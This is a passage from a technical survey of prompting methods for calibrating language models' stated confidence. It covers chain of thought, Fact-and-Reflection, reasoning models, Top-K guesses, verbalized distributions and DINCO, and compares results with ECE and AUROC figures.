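To get a chain of thought, Xiong's group extended their plain prompt with an instruction to analyze the question step by step. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put "Let's think step by step" after the question and asked for the answer and confidence at the end. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so the confidence depends on the reasoning as well as the question and the answer.

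A multi-step prompt also asks for a confidence in each step. If the model gives step $i$ a confidence of $C_i$, Xiong and colleagues compute the final confidence as

$$C=\prod_{i=1}^{n}C_i.$$

Five steps at 95% confidence each multiply to $0.95^5\approx 0.77$, and ten multiply to about 0.60. A model that gives every step at least 90% confidence can still end up with modest confidence in its final answer.

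If each $C_i$ is the chance that step $i$ is right given that the earlier steps were, the product is the chance that every step is right. If the model rates each step on its own, multiplying assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. A model that misreads the question may get every later step wrong for the same reason. When five steps are each right 95% of the time, the chance that all five are right can be anywhere from 0.75, if no two errors ever occur together, to 0.95, if they always do. The product, 0.77, is close to the bottom of that range. Multiplying also assumes that any wrong step makes the answer wrong, although a model sometimes corrects itself later. The product also depends on how many steps the model divides its work into. With each step rated at 95%, the same solution could get 0.77 in five steps and 0.60 in ten.

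The GPT-3.5 results are consistent with the method mainly lowering confidence. Compared with chain of thought, it reduced ECE from 37 to 27 points on law questions, where the model was right only about half the time. On grade-school math problems (GSM8K), it raised ECE from 10 to 22 points while accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. An ECE of 22 at that accuracy could mean an average confidence near 98% or near 54%, and the lower figure is more plausible because the method multiplies the confidences of several steps. If so, the method replaced mild overconfidence with worse underconfidence. On questions about dates, it improved ranking, raising AUROC from 57 to 72, possibly because harder questions need more steps and each extra step lowers the product.

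Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tried a version without the multiplication. They had four open 32-billion-parameter models reason in four steps and rate their confidence after each, then kept only the last rating. Compared with an ordinary chain of thought, ECE fell in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but AUROC also fell in six of them. In most cases, the stated confidence was closer to the accuracy on average but less useful for identifying mistakes.

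### Fact-and-Reflection

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, give the reasoning a fixed order. They start from psychological research on anchoring, the tendency to settle on the first relevant thing that comes to mind. People become less overconfident if they recall several facts before they start to reason, and the prompt imposes the same separation on a model:

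1. The model lists the facts it needs to answer the question.
2. It names a source for those facts.
3. It reasons over the facts it has listed.
4. It gives a final answer, and a further prompt or calculation provides the confidence.

For example, when asked what language Jamaicans speak, the model first lists English and Jamaican Creole, then names web pages about them. It reasons that there are two languages and answers "English and Creole". The model generates both the facts and the sources without looking anything up, and either can be wrong.

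The main experiment tested a version of GPT-3 on 329 questions. StrategyQA supplied 229 yes-or-no questions that require unstated reasoning steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and the other 100 were factual questions with short answers. The table gives accuracy and ECE in percentage points. Self-Ask is a rival prompt that has the model write and answer follow-up questions before giving its final answer. In this experiment, the model answered all the follow-up questions in one go.

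| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE of token probability | ECE of P(True) | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 60.3 | 25.5 | 35.1 | 30.3 |
| Chain of thought | 67.2 | 25.0 | 34.3 | 29.6 |
| Self-Ask | 60.4 | 17.0 | 35.0 | 26.0 |
| Fact-and-Reflection | 64.0 | 13.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 |

The main result, a fall in average ECE from 30.3 to 22.8, doesn't include written confidence. Zhao and colleagues left it out of the average because it had the worst calibration of the three confidence signals they tried. They show that written confidences were lower and more spread out with Fact-and-Reflection than with chain of thought, but still too high.

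Most of the improvement is in token probability, where ECE fell by 11.6 points. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points, which can explain about a third of that drop, and the rest must come from lower confidence. Some of the lower confidence may be due to wording, because the token score averages over every word of the answer and this prompt produced more answers with a comment attached, such as "False. There will need to be further research." Kim and Kang's experiments showed that the form of an answer can change its token probability a great deal. P(True), which comes from asking the model directly whether the answer is correct, improved by 3.5 points, about as much as accuracy did.

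The evidence for each separate step is weaker. Leaving out the sources raised average ECE to 28.4, and leaving out the reflection raised it to 29.5, but leaving out both gave 26.4. If both steps were useful, removing both would probably do more harm than removing either one. With 329 questions, differences of this size could easily be noise.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution. The model expressed a concern, such as a lack of evidence, in 8.8% of its answers with Fact-and-Reflection and 3.9% with chain of thought. With Fact-and-Reflection, 25% of the answers with a concern were right, compared with 67% of the others. Part of this gap arises because some of the answers with a concern were refusals, which were graded as wrong. The concerns were still useful for deciding which questions to look up. Adding outside knowledge to those questions improved accuracy by 68%, compared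 with 15% for the same number of randomly chosen questions.

The method also worked on three open 13-billion-parameter models from 2023. On StrategyQA, the ECE of their token probabilities fell from 19.4 to 11.1 for Vicuna, from 17.1 to 10.1 for Baichuan 2 and from 19.3 to 15.4 for Llama 2. Fang and colleagues later condensed the steps into one prompt, in which the model writes its confidence as a number, and used it as a baseline for newer models.

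### Better answers or lower confidence

A simple calculation can separate the two ways of lowering ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin, the gaps all have the same sign, and ECE is just average confidence minus accuracy. So

$$\text{average confidence}=\text{accuracy}+\mathrm{ECE}.$$

If some bins are underconfident, the model's average confidence is lower than the sum of its accuracy and ECE. When a new prompt raises accuracy by 20 points and lowers ECE by 20 points, the sum stays the same, which suggests that the model is right more often but no less confident.

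The extreme case is GPT-4 on GSM8K. Xiong and colleagues found that with chain of thought, it gave 100% confidence on every problem. Its accuracy was 93.6%, so its ECE was simply its error rate, 0.064, which would normally count as good calibration. With the plain request, low confidence had been a useful warning of a wrong answer on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.81. Chain of thought fixed most of the wrong answers, but AUROC dropped to 0.5 because the remaining ones had the same confidence as the correct answers.

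The same calculation works for other models. The table compares the plain request with chain of thought, using Xiong's results for GPT-3.5 and Fang's for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. All values are percentages or percentage points.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 28 → 80 | 66 → 10 | 94 → 90 |
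| GPT-3.5, dates | 47 → 73 | 48 → 23 | 95 → 96 |
| GPT-3.5, StrategyQA | 66 → 68 | 26 → 22 | 92 → 90 |
| GPT-3.5, law | 46 → 52 | 44 → 37 | 90 → 89 |
| GPT-3.5, business ethics | 67 → 61 | 23 → 30 | 90 → 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 12.8 → 85.1 | 83.3 → 13.3 | 96.1 → 98.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 32.8 → 43.2 | 57.0 → 40.3 | 89.8 → 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 72.6 → 74.2 | 19.9 → 15.6 | 92.5 → 89.8 |
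| Gemma-3-27B, GSM8K | 29.8 → 95.4 | 68.9 → 3.5 | 98.7 → 98.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B, MMLU-Pro | 44.5 → 64.9 | 49.9 → 26.6 | 94.4 → 91.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B, TriviaQA | 81.8 → 81.6 | 16.7 → 15.3 | 98.5 → 96.9 |

On mathematics, calibration improved almost entirely because the answers got better. Llama's ECE on GSM8K fell by 70 points, even though its implied average confidence rose slightly, from 96.1% to 98.4%. On business ethics, chain of thought made GPT-3.5's answers worse while its confidence stayed near 90%, so ECE rose.

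With chain of thought, Llama's Brier score on GSM8K fell from 0.810 to 0.139, but this drop adds little independent support for the method. A model that is right 85.1% of the time and always states 98.4% confidence would score about 0.144, achieving nearly all of the improvement without distinguishing between its answers. AUROC barely rose, from 0.538 to 0.569.

The results on the other datasets are less one-sided. On MMLU-Pro, Llama's ECE fell by 16.7 points. Higher accuracy accounts for 10.4 of those points and lower confidence for about 6.3. AUROC rose from 0.507, no better than chance, to 0.666. On TriviaQA, where accuracy hardly changed, AUROC rose from 0.650 to 0.733. So reasoning made Llama's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones on these datasets, though that confidence remained far too high.

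The baseline also makes the mathematics results look more dramatic than they would be in practice. Fang's plain prompt asked for two lines, the answer and the confidence, so the model had to solve a word problem without writing out any steps. Most users would let the model show its work, so the baseline accuracy of 12.8% isn't the relevant starting point for them.

Models that already reason before they answer, without being asked, are a better guide to what the instruction adds today. Fang and colleagues tested two from OpenAI, o3-mini and the open model gpt-oss-20B. Averaged over the three datasets, asking for a chain of thought raised o3-mini's ECE from 0.101 to 0.105 and gpt-oss-20B's from 0.159 to 0.179. o3-mini's change is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. For gpt-oss-20B, accuracy rose by 0.7 points while accuracy plus ECE rose by 2.7, so confidence probably rose more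 than accuracy did. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, likewise found that neither chain-of-thought nor multi-step prompts gave reasoning models a clear advantage over the plain request.

### Why factual questions gain less

Tian and colleagues concluded in 2023 that chain of thought does not improve written confidence. They tested GPT-3.5 on factual questions and asked for the probability in a second turn, with the reasoning still in the context. In this two-turn format, ECE was slightly lower with reasoning than without it: 0.110 against 0.131 on TriviaQA, 0.323 against 0.340 on SciQ, and 0.419 against 0.431 on TruthfulQA. But the plain one-turn request had a lower ECE than either, at 0.068, 0.234 and 0.389. After temperature scaling, the two-turn Brier score was worse with reasoning than without it on all three datasets, so the small gains in ECE don't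 indicate that the stated confidence was more informative.

This fits with the large gains on GSM8K because the two kinds of question use reasoning differently. A model solves a word problem by working out intermediate results, and if it can't write them down, it will often get the answer wrong. But it has to remember whether Humphry Davy isolated sodium or potassium first. Writing may help it recall a useful detail, such as a date, but it can't calculate the answer from the question. Without a large rise in accuracy, ECE can improve only if confidence becomes more realistic.

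An ordinary chain of thought doesn't reliably make that happen. A model that is unsure about Davy may write a fluent paragraph that leads to sodium, then base its confidence on that paragraph, even though one-sided reasoning is poor evidence that an answer is right. Zhao and colleagues suggest this mechanism to explain the overconfidence in their tests, where every other prompting method left GPT-3 more overconfident than the plain question did. They compare it to anchoring and point to phrases such as "from the steps we can conclude".

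### Models trained to reason at length

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of thought, usually with reinforcement learning. Older models write tidy derivations when asked to think step by step, but in these longer chains the model considers several answers, returns to earlier steps, and writes many phrases such as "wait" and "I'm not sure". If one-sided reasoning keeps confidence high, this style should lower it.

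Yoon and colleagues tested that by comparing six reasoning models with ordinary versions built on the same four 32-billion-parameter base models. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets were factual: TriviaQA, and NonambigQA, which contains only questions with one clear answer. The other four covered mathematics and other subjects from two difficult multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Every model got the same instructions to reason about the question, reason about its confidence, and then choose one of ten labelled ranges, from "almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

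The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. That count appears to leave out ECE on the four multiple-choice sets, where one more reasoning model did worse than its counterpart (0.105 against 0.094 on MMLU-Pro mathematics). The published tables also give identical results for QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode on all six sets, probably because of a copying error. If the error is in the Qwen3 rows, six of the 36 comparisons have no data of their own. Separate tests with phrases instead of ranges also favored Qwen3's thinking mode, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on those rows.

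The factual questions are the most informative, because reasoning did little to improve accuracy on them. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen answered 49.1% of questions correctly, compared with 51.7% for its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2.5-Instruct. ECE was 0.195 for the reasoning model and 0.297 for the ordinary one. Adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough estimate of an overconfident model's average confidence, which comes to 68.6% for the reasoning model and 81.4% for the ordinary one. The reasoning model was therefore slightly less accurate and much less confident, the opposite of what chain of thought did to Llama on GSM8K. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence ranges. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, though it rarely reported confidence below 55%.

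Yoon's group tested when confidence changed by cutting the reasoning off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and making the model answer immediately. When asked which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500, R1-Distill-Qwen correctly answered Cleisthenes at every point. Its confidence rose when a supporting detail appeared in the reasoning, fell when Pericles came up, and rose again after the reasoning ruled him out. Over both factual datasets, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily in most tests as more of the reasoning was kept. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best with no reasoning, much as Tian's results would suggest.

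### Which parts of the reasoning matter

Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked it again for an answer and its confidence. In one version, they cut the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. In another, they had GPT-4.1 delete hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 kept only the parts that directly supported the final answer, removing alternatives and backtracking. The last column reports accuracy as well as ECE on NonambigQA.

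| Reasoning given to the model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 | 0.686 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 | 0.681 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 | 0.762 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 | 0.841 |
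| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 | 0.816 |

Considering alternatives and backtracking mattered most, and having the model reason explicitly about its confidence made little difference. Without alternatives and backtracking, accuracy on NonambigQA barely changed, at 50%, but the implied confidence rose by more than 15 points. On TriviaQA, ECE was slightly worse than with no reasoning. When GPT-4.1 removed every doubt from the chain of thought, the model was about as overconfident as when it answered immediately.

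Removing the hedges made ECE worse but AUROC better. On TriviaQA, the model then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right. Yoon and colleagues say that having only two levels gave it an advantage in AUROC. But merging levels only turns some ordered pairs into ties, which raises AUROC only if those pairs were ordered wrongly more often than correctly. The hedges seem to have lowered confidence to a more realistic level while making it slightly worse at ranking the answers.

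These edits don't fully isolate the effect of each feature. Cutting alternatives and backtracking usually removes hedges too, and makes the text much shorter. In the published example, several paragraphs about whether the Order of the Elephant is Danish become four sentences that express no uncertainty. High confidence is reasonable after such a text, since it contains nothing against the answer. The experiment shows that the model's confidence responds to the doubts in its reasoning, but not that the original doubts reflected how likely the model was to be wrong. The better AUROC with complete reasoning than with none suggests that some did.

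A prompt can transfer part of this benefit to an ordinary model. Yoon's group put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's long reasoning into the prompts of three models that hadn't been trained to reason this way. ECE, Brier score and AUROC improved for all three on both factual datasets. The largest change was in GLM-4, whose ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126 while its accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 62.2%. Its implied average confidence dropped from 93% to 75%. Of the prompts in this section, this one has the clearest evidence of lowering written confidence without changing the answers much. It requires a longer prompt and produces a much longer reply.

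### When more reasoning adds confidence

Mei and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about reasoning models. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on five datasets, and found that stated confidence was typically above 85%, even for wrong answers. They then gave Claude and o3-mini low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. The effect depended on the questions:

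- On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence rose by about 5 points, but accuracy rose faster.
- On StrategyQA, neither accuracy nor ECE changed much.
- On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

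The clearest test used only questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. With more reasoning, average confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, even though their answers were still wrong. The test excludes mistakes that longer reasoning corrected, so it can't show whether the extra reasoning was worthwhile overall.

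Much of the apparent conflict with Yoon's results comes from what each group compared. Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason at length with models that don't, while Mei and colleagues compared a reasoning model with itself at different reasoning lengths and tested no ordinary models. They can both be right if reasoning lowers confidence when it brings up alternatives the model had overlooked, but further reasoning mostly adds support for the answer it has chosen. Consistent with this, calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues made models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning.

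The way the prompts asked for confidence explains some of the remaining difference. Mei's prompts asked for a number from 0 to 100, while Yoon's main prompt listed ten ranges with a phrase for each. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on NonambigQA nearly doubled, from 0.195 to 0.380. Three of the four reasoning models tested this way had a higher ECE on that dataset than their non-reasoning counterparts, although two of the differences were tiny. All four still had a higher AUROC than their counterparts on both factual datasets.

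So the advantage in discrimination holds up better than the advantage in calibration when the format changes. This is a fairly good reason to use a reasoning model on factual questions when deciding which answers to check first. But anyone who needs answers given 80% confidence to be right 80% of the time still has to test the exact prompt on questions with known answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that chain of thought disrupted base models' calibration on mathematics, but they measured vote frequency rather than written confidence, so the finding may not be further evidence against reasoning first. It does raise the question of when a model could predict how likely its answer is to be correct.

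### Confidence before and after the reasoning

Before working on a problem, a model can only estimate the probability that it will solve it. Once it has an answer, it can estimate the probability that this particular answer is correct. These are different probabilities, and both estimates can be calibrated.

Suppose a model solves 80% of a certain kind of problem. In 80% of its attempts, the result passes a final check, such as putting the solution back into the equation, and 95% of those answers are right. In the other 20%, the check fails and only 20% of the answers are right. Overall accuracy is $0.8\times 0.95+0.2\times 0.2=0.8$, so a confidence of 0.8 before the work is perfectly calibrated, as are confidences of 0.95 and 0.2 after it. But the later confidences separate the good attempts from the bad, which improves the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.07. Reasoning could ideally improve a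 model's confidence in this way, but only if its stated confidence reflects how the attempt went.

The starting point in Yoon's experiment differs from both of these. With the reasoning cut to 0%, the model has to answer at once and rate that answer, rather than predict whether it could find the right one with more work. On factual questions the difference is small, because accuracy stays about the same. In mathematics it can be large. Llama-3.1-8B solved 12.8% of the GSM8K problems when it had to answer immediately and 85.1% when it could reason. For a typical problem, a good estimate would be around 13% for "Is this quick answer right?" and around 85% for "Can I solve this?" Llama was asked the first question, and the 96% it reported was far too high. It would have been much closer as an answer to the second.

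The two estimates also help with different decisions. Confidence stated before the work can help a user decide whether a long attempt is worth making or whether to send the problem to a stronger model, while confidence stated afterwards can help them decide whether to check the result.

Nakkiran's theory suggests that the earlier estimate is harder, because a model often can't predict how much its own answers will vary on a problem that takes a page of working. Li and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning on correct answers, their Qwen2.5 model tended to be more confident beforehand on the problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. Anyone who used that confidence to decide which problems to send to a stronger model would tend to leave the smaller model with the ones it couldn't solve.

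## Listing alternative answers before assigning probabilities

When Yoon's group edited a model's reasoning, cutting the alternative answers and backtracking raised its confidence more than cutting its hedges did. A prompt can also ask for those alternatives directly. If the answers $A_1,\dots,A_K$ exclude one another, at most one of them is right, so

$$P(A_1)+P(A_2)+\dots+P(A_K)\le 1.$$

Any probability the model gives to sodium is then probability it can't give to potassium. The inequality alone doesn't lower confidence, because the model can satisfy it by giving 0.95 to one answer and 0.01 to each of three others. Listing alternatives helps only if the model gives them substantial probability.

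Two earlier psychology experiments suggest a similar effect in people. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had volunteers answer two-option general-knowledge questions and state how likely they were to be right. Volunteers who wrote down a reason against their chosen answer became better calibrated, while writing a reason in its favor made no difference. Four years later, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston studied how people judge research on the death penalty. Asking them to imagine that a study had come out the other way reduced their bias toward their own view, but asking them to be fair did not. Tian and colleagues cite this second experiment, known for the phrase "considering the opposite", as inspiration for their prompt, although it measured bias rather than calibration. In both experiments, people had to think about the case against their view.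 Most of the prompts below are less demanding because they ask only for the names of other answers.

### The Top-K prompt

Suppose a model is asked which metal Humphry Davy isolated first, this time without the two options. With the plain request, it might answer "potassium" with a probability of 0.9. In their Top-K prompt, Tian and colleagues ask the model for its $K$ best guesses and the probability that each is correct, with no other words. With $K=4$, the reply might be potassium 0.60, sodium 0.30, calcium 0.05 and barium 0.03. They take the guess with the highest probability as the answer, here potassium at 0.60, and ignore the rest. All four guesses come from one response, not from sampling the model four times. The prompt doesn't include an instruction that the probabilities must add up to at most one, so a model can reply with 0.7 for potassium and 0.5 for sodium.

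Tian's group compared asking for one, two and four guesses, where one guess is the plain request. The table shows their results on SciQ, the science exam questions. Selective accuracy, which they call "AUC", is not the same as AUROC. It depends on both how many answers are right and how well confidence ranks them, and higher is better.

| Model | ECE with 1, 2 and 4 guesses | Selective accuracy with 1, 2 and 4 guesses |
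|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.234, 0.132, 0.065 | 0.744, 0.766, 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201, 0.140, 0.056 | 0.843, 0.813, 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.265, 0.207, 0.151 | 0.663, 0.693, 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.204, 0.134, 0.048 | 0.776, 0.754, 0.711 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.196, 0.153, 0.105 | 0.648, 0.667, 0.648 |

Asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses removed nearly three quarters of its expected calibration error (ECE) but barely changed its selective accuracy. GPT-4 and Claude 2 had similar drops in ECE, but their selective accuracy got worse. The prompt mostly lowered the models' confidence without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

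After the researchers used labelled answers to temperature-scale each set of confidences, GPT-3.5's Brier score was 0.214 with one guess and 0.209 with four. GPT-4's rose from 0.165 to 0.185, and Claude 2's from 0.201 to 0.216. Extra guesses therefore add almost nothing after scaling, and sometimes make the scores worse. They are more useful when no labelled answers are available. On SciQ, four guesses gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 a lower ECE than temperature scaling gave their plain confidences, though Claude 1 and Llama 2 did better with scaling.

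A prompt that lowers confidence helps only when confidence is too high. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses raised its already low ECE on TriviaQA from 0.024 to 0.041, but cut its ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.350 to 0.198.

### Asking for a whole probability distribution

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, add the missing constraint that the confidences must sum to exactly 1. Their verbalized probability distribution prompt instructs the model to reason step by step, propose possible answers, and give each a confidence. On open questions, where the model can't list every answer, it proposes fewer than five and assigns the remaining probability to "None of the above". For the Davy question, it might give potassium 0.55, sodium 0.30, calcium 0.05 and none of the above 0.10. The answer with the highest confidence is again the final one.

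They compared this prompt with the plain request and with Top-K for two guesses, and had the model reason first each time. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro and two medical exams, MedQA and the much harder MedXpertQA. The open questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and MedCaseReasoning, which requires diagnosing a patient. The table averages the results over the datasets of each kind and lists the plain request first, then Top-K, then the distribution.

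| Model and questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.425, 0.393, 0.202 | 0.658, 0.655, 0.670 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | 0.630, 0.570, 0.331 | 0.645, 0.640, 0.681 |
| Qwen3-30B, multiple choice | 0.313, 0.302, 0.171 | 0.656, 0.645, 0.680 |
| Qwen3-30B, open | 0.519, 0.477, 0.274 | 0.626, 0.634, 0.681 |
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263, 0.178, 0.136 | 0.648, 0.734, 0.760 |
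| GPT-4.1, open | 0.277, 0.186, 0.100 | 0.679, 0.705, 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.241, 0.195, 0.143 | 0.689, 0.707, 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-V3, open | 0.285, 0.242, 0.094 | 0.712, 0.671, 0.731 |

The distribution prompt had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC in every row. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the plain request, so better answers can't explain the improvement. Most of the improvement comes from lower confidence, but some comes from better ranking, especially for GPT-4.1 on multiple choice. Asking for just two guesses raised GPT-4.1's AUROC there from 0.648 to 0.734, a larger gain than Tian's results suggest. Two guesses did not improve the small Qwen model's AUROC. More guesses did little to lower its ECE on MMLU-Pro, which was 0.230 with two guesses, 0.233 with four and 0.216 with a guess for every option.

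The distribution prompt made calibration worse on easy questions, which the averages don't show. GPT-4.1 got about 94% of MedQA right with each prompt, but its ECE rose from 0.053 with the plain request to 0.073 with the distribution. A model with that accuracy can't have an ECE above 0.06 if it is only overconfident, so some of its confidence must have become too low. DeepSeek-V3's ECE on the same exam more than tripled, from 0.029 to 0.096. On MedXpertQA, where GPT-4.1 was right about 40% of the time, the distribution prompt cut its ECE from 0.564 to 0.290. The prompt therefore helps where a model is often wrong, but the plain request may be better for questions the model is known to answer very well.

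Models trained to reason at length also benefited. Averaged over all five datasets, GPT-5-mini's ECE was 0.154 with the plain request, 0.143 with two guesses and 0.104 with the distribution. Its AUROC rose only from 0.760 to 0.778.

Wang, Ma and Liu removed the instructions one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the rule that confidences must sum to 1, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple choice rose from 0.136 to 0.223, and Qwen3-4B's from 0.202 to 0.391. Without the "None of the above" option, Qwen3-4B's ECE on open questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501, probably because it had to spread all its probability over a list that often lacked the right answer.

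They also dropped the rule and divided each confidence by the total themselves. This brought GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple choice down to 0.109, lower than when the model balanced the confidences itself, so simple division can evidently achieve much of the calibration. On open questions, however, it made the ranking worse, reducing AUROC from 0.718 to 0.674.

### Rating each rival separately

When a model gives confidences for several answers in a single list, they may sum to 1 only because the model adjusted them to do so. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that this discards useful information. If the model rates each alternative answer separately, without the other ratings in the prompt, the total shows how consistent its beliefs are.

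They expect the total to be too high when the model knows little, because of what they call suggestibility. A model that has never learned when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60% to "born in 1980" and, in another conversation, 60% to "born in 1990". Seeing a claim in the prompt makes it more willing to accept it. Suppose this multiplies the model's underlying confidence $\ell(c)$ in each claim $c$ by the same factor $\beta$ for all answers to a question, so that the model reports $f(c)=\beta\,\ell(c)$. If the claims are exclusive and one of them must be true, the underlying confidences sum to 1, and therefore

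$$\sum_c f(c)=\beta\sum_c \ell(c)=\beta.$$

The total of the ratings estimates the inflation, and dividing by it recovers $\ell(c)$.

In a test of this idea, Qwen3-8B produced ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions and rated its confidence in each candidate separately. A coherent model's ratings would add up to about 1 when it knows the answer, and to nearly 0 when it doesn't know and recognizes that none of its candidates is convincing. Some of the questions Qwen3-8B answered wrongly did have totals near 0. But the totals for wrongly answered questions had a long upper tail, and their mean and median were higher than those for correctly answered questions. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA. This is good evidence that high totals are a warning sign of wrong answers. It is weaker evidence that suggestibility is the cause, since a model that tends to say yes whenever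 it lacks information would produce the same totals.

Their method, DINCO (short for Distractor-Normalized Coherence), has five steps:

1. The model answers the question. Call this answer $c_0$.
2. It generates rival answers, the distractors. Where possible this uses beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and returns distinct answers.
3. In separate prompts, it rates $c_0$ and each rival, either with P(True) or with a written number.
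4. A small language model trained to detect implication and contradiction gives each rival two weights between 0 and 1. The weight $u(c)$ is low if other rivals have the same meaning, and $d(c)$ is low if the rival doesn't contradict $c_0$.
5. The rating of $c_0$ is divided by the weighted total, then averaged with the share of repeated samples that agree with $c_0$, written $s(c_0)$.

In symbols,

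$$\beta=\max\Bigl(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_{c}f(c)\,u(c)\,d(c)\Bigr),\qquad \mathrm{DINCO}(c_0)=\frac12\cdot\frac{f(c_0)}{\beta}+\frac12\,s(c_0).$$

The maximum stops the division from raising confidence when the model rates none of the rivals as plausible. The sampling term is needed because the answer a model is most likely to generate is often not the one it rates highest. For Qwen3-8B, the two matched on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

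One example question is what Carla kept in her cello case in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights*. The reference answer is a machine gun. Qwen3-8B answered "a gun" and rated it 1.00, but it also rated a bomb 1.00, a stash of drugs 1.00 and a set of keys 0.92. It rated "a jar of pickles" and "a jar of pickled gherkins" near 1, but each counted about half because they mean the same thing. It also rated "a secret weapon" highly, but that answer barely counted because a gun can be a secret weapon. The weighted total was 5.91, so the confidence in "a gun" fell to $1.00/5.91\approx 0.17$. If the main answer and two of five further samples agreed, $s$ would be 3/6, and the final score would be $(0.17+0.50)/2\approx 0.33$.

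Unlike a fixed rescaling, this division can change how answers rank by confidence. Suppose a model rates its answers to two different questions at 0.95 each. If the ratings of the alternative answers add up to 0.05 for the first question and 3 for the second, the confidences become 0.95 and 0.24. If totals tend to be higher when the model is wrong, AUROC should improve along with ECE.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and for the two larger models on SimpleQA. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC. The rating alone is P(True). The text-only version uses written numbers and asks the model to list the rival answers.

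| Method | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | 0.240, 0.817 | 0.547, 0.644 | 0.409, 0.617 |
| Top-K with ten guesses | 0.341, 0.604 | 0.338, 0.632 | 0.535, 0.566 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.236, 0.785 | 0.220, 0.750 | 0.170, 0.748 |
| Rating divided by total | 0.171, 0.853 | 0.164, 0.729 | 0.105, 0.662 |
| DINCO | 0.097, 0.879 | 0.089, 0.786 | 0.088, 0.762 |
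| DINCO, text only | not tested | 0.161, 0.605 | 0.079, 0.697 |

Dividing by the total improved both scores for all three models, even without the sampling term. In Tian's Top-K results, by contrast, the level improved but the ranking mostly didn't. Listing ten guesses at once gave a worse AUROC here than the rating alone for every model in the table.

The division can also lower ratings too far. For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, it raised ECE from 0.153 to 0.194 while improving AUROC from 0.862 to 0.880. Since dividing can only lower a rating, it probably made a moderately overconfident model underconfident. Adding agreement among samples lowered Qwen3-32B's ECE to 0.065, but it raised ECE from 0.084 to 0.177 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B.

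Without the weights, Qwen3-8B's ECE after division was 0.358 instead of 0.171, worse than that of the original rating, because different wordings of its own answer counted as rival answers. The full method used five rivals and five samples per question, which took 32% more computation than measuring agreement among ten samples.

The same procedure works on longer texts if another model first splits them into single claims. Wang and Stengel-Eskin reduced the ECE for claims in short biographies by Qwen3-8B from 0.433 to 0.076. AUROC rose from 0.625 to 0.767, which is about the same as the AUROC for agreement among samples.

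### Questions with several correct answers

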